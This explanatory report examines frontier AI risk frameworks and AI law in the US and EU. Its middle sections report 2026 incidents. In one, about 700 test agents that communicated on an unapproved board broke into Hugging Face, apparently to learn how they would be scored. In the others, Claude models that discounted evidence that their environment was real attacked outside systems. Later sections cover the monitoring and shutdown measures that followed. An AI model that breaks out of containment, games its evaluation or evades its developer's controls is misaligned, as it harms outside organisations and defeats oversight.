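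The threshold for automated research shows why wording matters. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If progress normally makes a model nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one year, which makes the model 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective. A reader who took "double" to mean 2 × 9, or 18, would conclude far too early that a company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out an ambiguity in an earlier version.

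In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal duties. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### When a company may break its own rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless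 ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

Fortune (2025) reported a year earlier that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, would consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model.

The argument has some force, because one company's pause does little to protect anyone from another company's model. But every company can use it at the same time to excuse its own model. Suppose five companies have similar models, any one of which would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. Once four are on sale, the fifth adds nothing, so its developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero. Each of the other four can truthfully report that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing. Together the five companies have tripled the risk, but none of their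 separate analyses shows the increase.

Anthropic has some safeguards against this. If it relies heavily on such an argument, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve. It must also publish its reasoning about competitors and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. But it makes no firm promise to stop in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

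### Should there be a number?

Frontier frameworks are narrower than NIST's framework and, on paper, stricter. They cover only a few catastrophic harms, and the developer names in advance the capabilities that will require it to act, whereas NIST leaves each organisation to set its own limits. These capabilities indicate a hazard, but they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

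Nuclear and aviation regulators go further and use numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. US and European aviation authorities expect any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers estimate these risks by multiplying the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each layer of protection fails.

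For a model that could help with weapons, a similar sum might look like this, where *A* is the number of serious attempts a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's full help, and *b* is the share of attempts that safeguards block:

$$\text{attacks per year} = A \times s \times (1-b) = 10 \times 0.01 \times (1-0.95) = 0.005$$

That is one attack every 200 years, but nobody knows these inputs well. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the share that gets past the safeguards could each be ten times lower or higher, the estimate could range from one attack in 200,000 years to five a year. A company under pressure to launch could choose defensible inputs that keep the estimate within almost any limit.

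One argument against numerical limits is that developers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of data reactor engineers have on how often pumps and valves fail. Another is that attackers, unlike failing equipment, look for weaknesses in the safety system. Once one attacker finds a way past a safeguard, others can copy it, so blocking 95% of attempts this month is weak evidence of how many will be blocked next month. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

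Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that the calculation is useful even when its result is not, because the developer has to state its assumptions and outsiders can then dispute them one at a time. Developers can also use the calculation to answer some smaller questions reliably. For example, if the share of attempts that safeguards block falls from 95% to 80%, four times as many get through, so the risk quadruples whatever the values of *A* and *s*. Nuclear engineers also face uncertain inputs, since a single flood can stop two backup generators that their calculations treated as independent, but they still find the calculations worthwhile.

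Developers describe residual risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a long argument about misalignment with eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The report rates the risk as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The two labels don't show how much the risk increased.

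Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. In an earlier report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. If the report had given a range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 a year", Anthropic and METR could at least have worked out how much they disagreed.

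A limit on the overall probability of catastrophe would likely be premature, because no regulator could check whether a developer had met it. It is more practical for a regulator or developer to limit things developers can measure, such as the share of skilled test attacks that get past a safeguard or the time it takes to stop a model. Meeting these limits would not show that the total risk is acceptable, but it would be clear when a company had exceeded one.

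### Decisions that the frameworks changed

The clearest evidence that these plans affect what developers do comes from 2025. In May, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people who have basic technical knowledge make weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk, though it had no definitive proof that the agent had reached that level. Google DeepMind also reported that a model had set off one of its early warning alerts.

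Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), vetting for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so a company that wanted only to look responsible would have had reason to wait for firmer evidence. Voluntary commitments seem to have led Anthropic to adopt them earlier.

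It is less clear whether the safeguards then worked as intended. The same blog post on the August 2026 report describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. The safeguard had been weaker than Anthropic believed, and the company had to revise its past rating of the weapons risk when it discovered the gap.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one. Two weeks later it replaced its whole risk-management policy, and it has since adjusted its definitions of the research threshold and the upper weapons threshold. Companies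 ought to correct vague definitions, but when a developer redefines a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders have little way to tell whether it is correcting the definition or avoiding the consequences.

Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos as an example of a high threshold leading to a decision against public release. Anthropic initially kept the model from the general public because of its cyber abilities. Yet the company's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it seems to have relied on its judgement rather than on a commitment written in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

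Anthropic eventually announced that it had met its research threshold, in a 10 November filing for its share sale quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not believe that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

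If METR is right, Anthropic recognised several months late that the threshold had been reached. The timing matters because reaching the threshold brings new duties, such as having an outside reviewer examine any risk report from which Anthropic has removed important information.

### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious test came from accidents inside the companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated were communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the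 evaluation.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

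The companies had foreseen this kind of danger only in general terms. The definition of loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model evading its developer's controls, which fits the Hugging Face case well. It also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but doesn't mention breaking into computers. The older *Preparedness Framework* listed getting around safety mechanisms as a "research category", a risk OpenAI was still learning to measure. Unlike the three main dangers, it had no threshold that would trigger safeguards.

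The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but calls the proposed safeguards against them inadequate. It also criticizes the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Breaking into another organisation's computers during a test falls far short of that, so Anthropic could have judged its catastrophic risk correctly even though four break-ins occurred. The incidents are stronger evidence of weak containment than of an imminent catastrophe, but weak containment would matter much more with a more capable model.

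Rules tied to release were also poorly suited to the timing of the July break-in. OpenAI required protection throughout development only for models it classed as Critical, and it had not yet classed any model that way when the break-in happened. Its monitoring focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and OpenAI said the monitoring did not cover all training and other use of models with tools.

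A company learns whether a model can break into well-protected systems by letting it try, so the test itself may be the first dangerous use. When an if-then commitment requires strict safeguards only after the model passes, the company runs the test under weaker ones. Developers therefore have to contain the model during the test as if it already had the ability.

Official advice does not yet fully account for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, sensibly recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping options for rollback and shutdown. But it calls for evaluations and safeguards to be in place "before deployment", which would have been too late in July.

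### What the companies changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company described these steps on 18 August. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources towards safety.

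OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of one it calls Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

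If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 252,000 actions in the hour before the pause. By November OpenAI had added faster measures, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separately for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and, for research work, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

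In 35 seconds, the same 700 agents would take about 2,450 actions. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so the automatic stop and the lack of an internet connection probably matter more.

Anthropic has made larger promises about outside scrutiny. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause keeps a more dangerous model away from the public, but it does not stop testing, during which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened.

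The written frameworks have changed less than the practices. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the version that took effect on 8 July, before any of the break-ins became public. A company can improve its practices without rewriting its policy, but outsiders might not notice if it later drops a practice that was never written down.

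Outsiders have little evidence for judging OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) describes online commenters who asked what evidence would let them verify the company's work on its safeguards, and others who suspected marketing or an excuse for disappointing training runs. These suspicions are hard to disprove, but the pause came at an awkward time for a publicity exercise. OpenAI's operating loss had reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to figures 刘 cites, and investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly.

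*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for this work. But OpenAI says the team remains.

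## When does the law require or reward risk management?

A company can drop a voluntary promise to manage risk whenever it wants. The law can strengthen such promises by protecting companies from some lawsuits if they manage risk, by having an existing regulator examine how they do it, or by requiring them to do it, but for many uses of AI the law does none of these.

### Where no law requires it

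No general federal law in the United States requires private companies to manage the risks of AI before harm occurs. In most states, the pharmacy could put its chatbot online without assessing the risks. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but none is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Companies can still face legal action after harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

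A lawsuit filed four months after the break-in came too late to prevent it, but it may make other developers more careful. It may also make them careful about what they write down. If a developer's own risk assessment warned that agents might escape from a test and the developer did nothing, the assessment is strong evidence against it. A developer that never assessed the risk avoids creating that evidence. Courts can reduce this advantage by asking what a competent developer would have foreseen, but a firm's lawyers may still prefer to keep few written records. A safe harbour, which protects firms that follow a recognised framework, is meant to change that preference.

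### Safe harbours

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a safe harbour of this kind. The act forbids a short list of deliberate abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, but doesn't require risk management. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing or outside feedback. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

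This protection is narrow. Having NIST documents is not enough, because the company must also have found the violation. The act covers only intentional discrimination, so a lender whose assistant mistakenly refuses older applicants probably hasn't violated it and has little need of the defence. Federal credit law is the bigger legal risk for the lender, and a Texas statute offers no protection from it.

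A safe harbour is worth no more to a firm than the expected liability it removes. In Shavell's model, that liability is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. The earlier example had a 5% chance of a $100 million harm. For the firm with $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, complete immunity is worth only $250,000, which might pay for a $200,000 risk assessment but not for the $1 million safeguard. For a large firm that is certain to be sued and able to pay, immunity is worth $5 million. Safe harbours therefore appeal most to firms that already fear lawsuits and so already have a reason to take care.

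A badly designed safe harbour can increase harm. Without one, the large firm buys the safeguard because it saves more than it costs. But if a new law grants immunity to any firm with a complete set of risk-management documents, which cost $200,000, the firm can save money by buying the documents and skipping the safeguard. Expected harm then rises from $1 million to $5 million, and the victims can't sue. To avoid this, lawmakers have to make the protection depend on what the firm did about its risks, and someone has to check what it did.

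### Supervision by an existing regulator

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can already ask a bank about an AI system before it harms anyone. The agency can also fine a national bank or order it to correct unsafe practices.

Until recently, the examiners had little specific guidance on newer AI. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their long-standing guidance on managing the risks of financial models. The new version excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, addresses that gap with a framework for examiners.

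The framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system to act, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

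The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. By these criteria, the lender's assistant would probably get a fairly high risk rating, because it affects people's access to credit and an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a job before anyone corrects the mistake. Human checks on every refusal would lower the rating if the checkers have time to do them properly.

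An examiner could use the framework to ask what would make the bank suspend the assistant, and whether loan officers could take over. But Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Its wording is accordingly tentative, with controls that "could increase" as the consequences of failure grow. Banks also don't have to set a separate risk tolerance for AI, but are supposed to manage its risks within existing categories such as credit, compliance and operations.

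That approach avoids duplicate paperwork, but it can also hide harm to customers. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. If the lender makes $500 on a typical loan, 30 wrongful refusals a month cost it $15,000 in lost profit, which is trivial for a bank even though the refusals are serious for the 30 people. An examiner looking for threats to the bank's finances would have little reason to investigate the refusals, although one checking compliance with the credit discrimination laws might.

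Supervision also applies only to firms that have a supervisor, so the OCC's examiners may never visit a lender that is not a bank, even if it uses the same assistant.

### Why require management instead of results?

Lawmakers who want to reach every firm can impose a duty directly, but they then have to decide what to require. Coglianese and Crum prefer flexible "leashes" to fixed rules because a regulator who writes a fixed rule has to know in advance which action or result is right. That is hard when AI systems differ so much in design and data and keep changing after release.

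One of their examples is a ban on using race in an AI model. The model could still discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban might even make discrimination worse if it stopped developers from looking for it. Management-based regulation would instead require a developer to look for discrimination from any source, record what it found and reduce it.

Coglianese and Crum still see a place for fixed rules. A regulator can hold a car's AI-assisted brakes to the same test as any other brakes, and could require every chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Such rules work for problems people already understand, while a duty to manage risk covers problems nobody has identified yet.

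They suggest deciding which systems need a leash by asking whether society would regulate a person doing the same job. It would regulate a driver or a doctor, but probably not a friend who recommends films. They also suggest a shorter leash for a system with a bad record, which might mean that its developer has to monitor it more often, publish more test results or get a regulator to approve its plan.

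One objection is that firms end up writing their own rules. If a law requires only a plan, a responsible executive and regular reviews, a lender can set almost any risk tolerance and still comply, as it can under the NIST framework.

Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may "go through the motions" of compliance. They want regulators or independent auditors to examine firms continually, with access to information about how their AI systems were trained and how they work. They cite the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of Uber's plans might have called for more testing in the dark.

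The inspectors' skill matters a great deal. In the lender's fourth month, an inspector who read the procedures would have found that a trained person checked every refusal. Only an inspector who knew to ask for the results of the planted-error tests would have discovered that the checkers' success rate had dropped from 70% to 40%. Few agencies have many people who would know to ask for those results.

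Inspections also need consequences. A firm that saves *s* by ignoring a duty, and faces a fine *F* with probability *d*, gains from ignoring it unless

$$d \times F > s$$

If ignoring the duty saves $1 million and the fine is $15 million, the regulator has to catch more than one offender in 15 to make violations unprofitable. With a fine of only $1 million, a firm that is certain to be caught still breaks even. Competent inspectors and serious penalties can make firms carry out their plans, but firms still decide how much risk those plans allow unless the law sets a limit.

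### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed example of a direct duty. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system, which usually means the developer. A European lender that built its own loan assistant would be the provider and would have to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the assistant as intended
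2. estimate and evaluate those risks, including under misuse that the lender could reasonably foresee
3. evaluate further risks that show up in monitoring after release
4. adopt measures aimed at the risks it has found

The Act requires risk management to continue throughout the system's life, with regular reviews and updates. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against the risks it cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A lender therefore couldn't leave a fixable fault in the assistant and just warn its staff about it.

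Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds it has defined in advance. It must also consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Coglianese and Crum highlight that the provider must take account of the knowledge, training and experience it can expect users to have. If it designed the software for experienced underwriters, for example, it would have to reassess the risks before selling it to a shop that offers loans at the till.

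The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this. For most uses on its high-risk list, including credit, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Article 9 is therefore open to much the same objection as the NIST framework, but a provider cannot skip the parts it dislikes, and an authority can demand its records and disagree with its judgement.

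The authority can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of at most €300,000. If a proper safeguard costs €1 million, the fine alone won't persuade the start-up to pay for it, but an order to take the product off the market might, because the start-up could lose all its revenue.

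### When the duty begins

The political agreement to delay Article 9 is now law. The new dates are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council of the EU press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as the loan assistant | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a product that EU safety law covers, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

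The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), just in time to stop the first group of duties from applying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to oversee compliance were late. Companies would have had to meet general requirements without the detailed standards meant to show them how.

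That is a fair reason for some delay, but a European lender can use an assistant for another 16 months without doing anything under Article 9, while more of its business comes to depend on the assistant. By the time the duty applies, fixing a basic design fault may be much more expensive, as Collingridge would have predicted.

The Omnibus also changed who has to comply. The AI Act treats some AI as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Union explains that, under the new definition, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, and the provider determines the intended purpose. AI meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count. This spares makers of harmless features a lot of work, but it also gives makers some reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

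The EEAS release describes a way to lift AI Act requirements that duplicate those in a sector's own safety laws, such as the laws on medical devices. A maker of sepsis software could then do one risk assessment instead of two. The European Union states that lifting them must not lower the level of protection.

One change lets companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. A European lender may therefore have a lawful way to get better data than the US lender, which had to guess applicants' race from names and addresses.

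Other parts of the Act were not delayed. DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the Omnibus is "not a suspension of the AI Act". The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such images breaks the ban only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, so whether the product is legal depends on how well the provider manages that risk.

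### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

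Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. That list probably explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers more risks than its Preparedness Framework. The developer also decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, reports its tests and reasoning to the AI Office when it releases a model, and reports serious incidents.

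The developer still proposes its own risk tolerance, but a regulator reads the reasoning and can challenge it. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the AI Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on public disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risks are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, and risks from the company's internal use of its models.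 Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the act protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding, because the state can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework. However, the developer may change the framework, even to drop an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also gives developers a reason to promise less, since "we will stop training within an hour" is much easier to break than "we will respond appropriately". Public criticism counters this incentive, as would a state requirement for more specific wording.

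The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was about that much every eleven minutes. The fine alone will hardly matter to a developer this large, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules may well matter, especially if injured people can use that finding in court.

### How Colorado repealed its law before it began

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered high-risk systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers also had to have a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year and after major changes.

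Colorado's act made the NIST framework, which is voluntary federal guidance, into something close to a legal standard. It required a deployer's programme to be reasonable in light of that framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also created a safe harbour, giving a company that found and fixed its own violation a defence if it was following one of them.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, warning of a "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a group to revise it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for now.

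On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which both houses had passed by large majorities. It repealed the risk-management and impact-assessment duties before anyone had to comply with them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) sets out what companies must do from 1 January 2027, unless a court intervenes:

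- tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the system's part in it, within 30 days
- let people correct wrong personal data
- offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Under the law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the available evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. Developers must also give deployers documents on the system's limits and known risks. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he or she must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing it.

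Supporters of the change wanted to spare companies work they considered too complicated and expensive. Their concern was reasonable, because a mid-sized employer that bought software to sort job applications would have needed a risk-management programme, yearly assessments and probably a consultant. Notices are cheaper, and an explanation may be more useful to a rejected applicant than an assessment in the company's files. No one can say whether the old duties would have prevented enough discrimination to justify their cost, because the state never tried them.

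The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, takes the opposite view in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the industries most likely to use such systems, and gave people no right to sue under the act. Under the exemptions, the hospital described earlier would have to give only a general notice about its use of advanced technology, and the pharmacy's chatbot falls outside the law because it only provides information.

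The new law covers the lender, at least in part, so the lender's case shows what switching from risk management to individual rights would mean. Each month the lender wrongly refuses 30 people after its own checks. Suppose one in five of them asks for a review and the reviewers spot half of the mistakes. Only three of the 30 then get their loans. Better notices might persuade more people to ask, but the assistant will make the same mistakes next month, and the law doesn't require the lender to find out why.

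People who ask for a review also see only their own case. If 20 of the 30 are over 65, none of them can tell that from a letter. Victims can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and liability is divided between developer and deployer according to fault. But someone first has to notice the pattern. The 2024 act would have required the lender to look for it and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general.

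## Do organisations do what the frameworks ask?

Colorado repealed its risk-management duties before anyone could see whether companies would carry them out. A narrower New York City law, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. A bias audit is only one part of risk management, but this law is the best-studied case of what organisations do when that part is mandatory.

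### New York City's bias audits

The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer then has to post a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

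If the software selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 170 of 400 women (42.5%), the impact ratio for women is 0.85. A long-standing federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

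Those figures show how many employers visibly complied, but not how many broke the law. The paper gives seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Three may be lawful: the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or sends its notices by email or post. The other four would probably be breaches: the employer has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, has the audit results but keeps them private, or has posted them where few people will look.

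The second reason is the hardest to check. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors such as a recruiter's judgement. Suppose two banks rent the same program for ranking applicants. The first tells its recruiters to interview the top 50, so it needs an audit. The second tells its recruiters to give the ranking no more weight than the CV, and concludes that it doesn't need one. If the second bank's recruiters are busy and interview the top 50 anyway, the software has the same influence at both banks, but an outsider cannot tell.

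Employers also have a financial reason not to look for bias, and *Null Compliance* calls the likely result "deliberate ignorance". The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that expects a one in 20 chance of being caught therefore faces an expected fine of at most about $27,000 a year. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth far more than that.

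This incentive can also make hiring software look fairer in published audits than it is. Nearly all the impact ratios that the students found were above 0.8, but employers with lower ratios may have chosen not to publish them. Suppose 100 employers test their software, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If half of those with good results publish them and only one of those with bad results does, 30 of the 31 published audits (97%) look good, even though 40% of the employers have a problem.

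Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so this gap doesn't measure how many companies break the law either.

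The search took so long partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, so people could check whether a tool had become fairer only if they had saved a copy the year before.

Gerchick and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in the audits themselves. Some used "test data" in ways the researchers consider problematic, and many lacked information on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 100 men and 100 women applied without stating their sex, and the software selected 50 of those men and 20 of those women. The overall selection rates would then be 50% for men and 38% for women. The impact ratio for women would be 0.76, but the audit would still report 0.85. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the impact ratios of many audited tools could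 fall below 0.8 once the missing applicants are counted.

The audits don't cover age or disability at all. A tool that rejected most applicants over 60 could therefore pass with excellent ratios.

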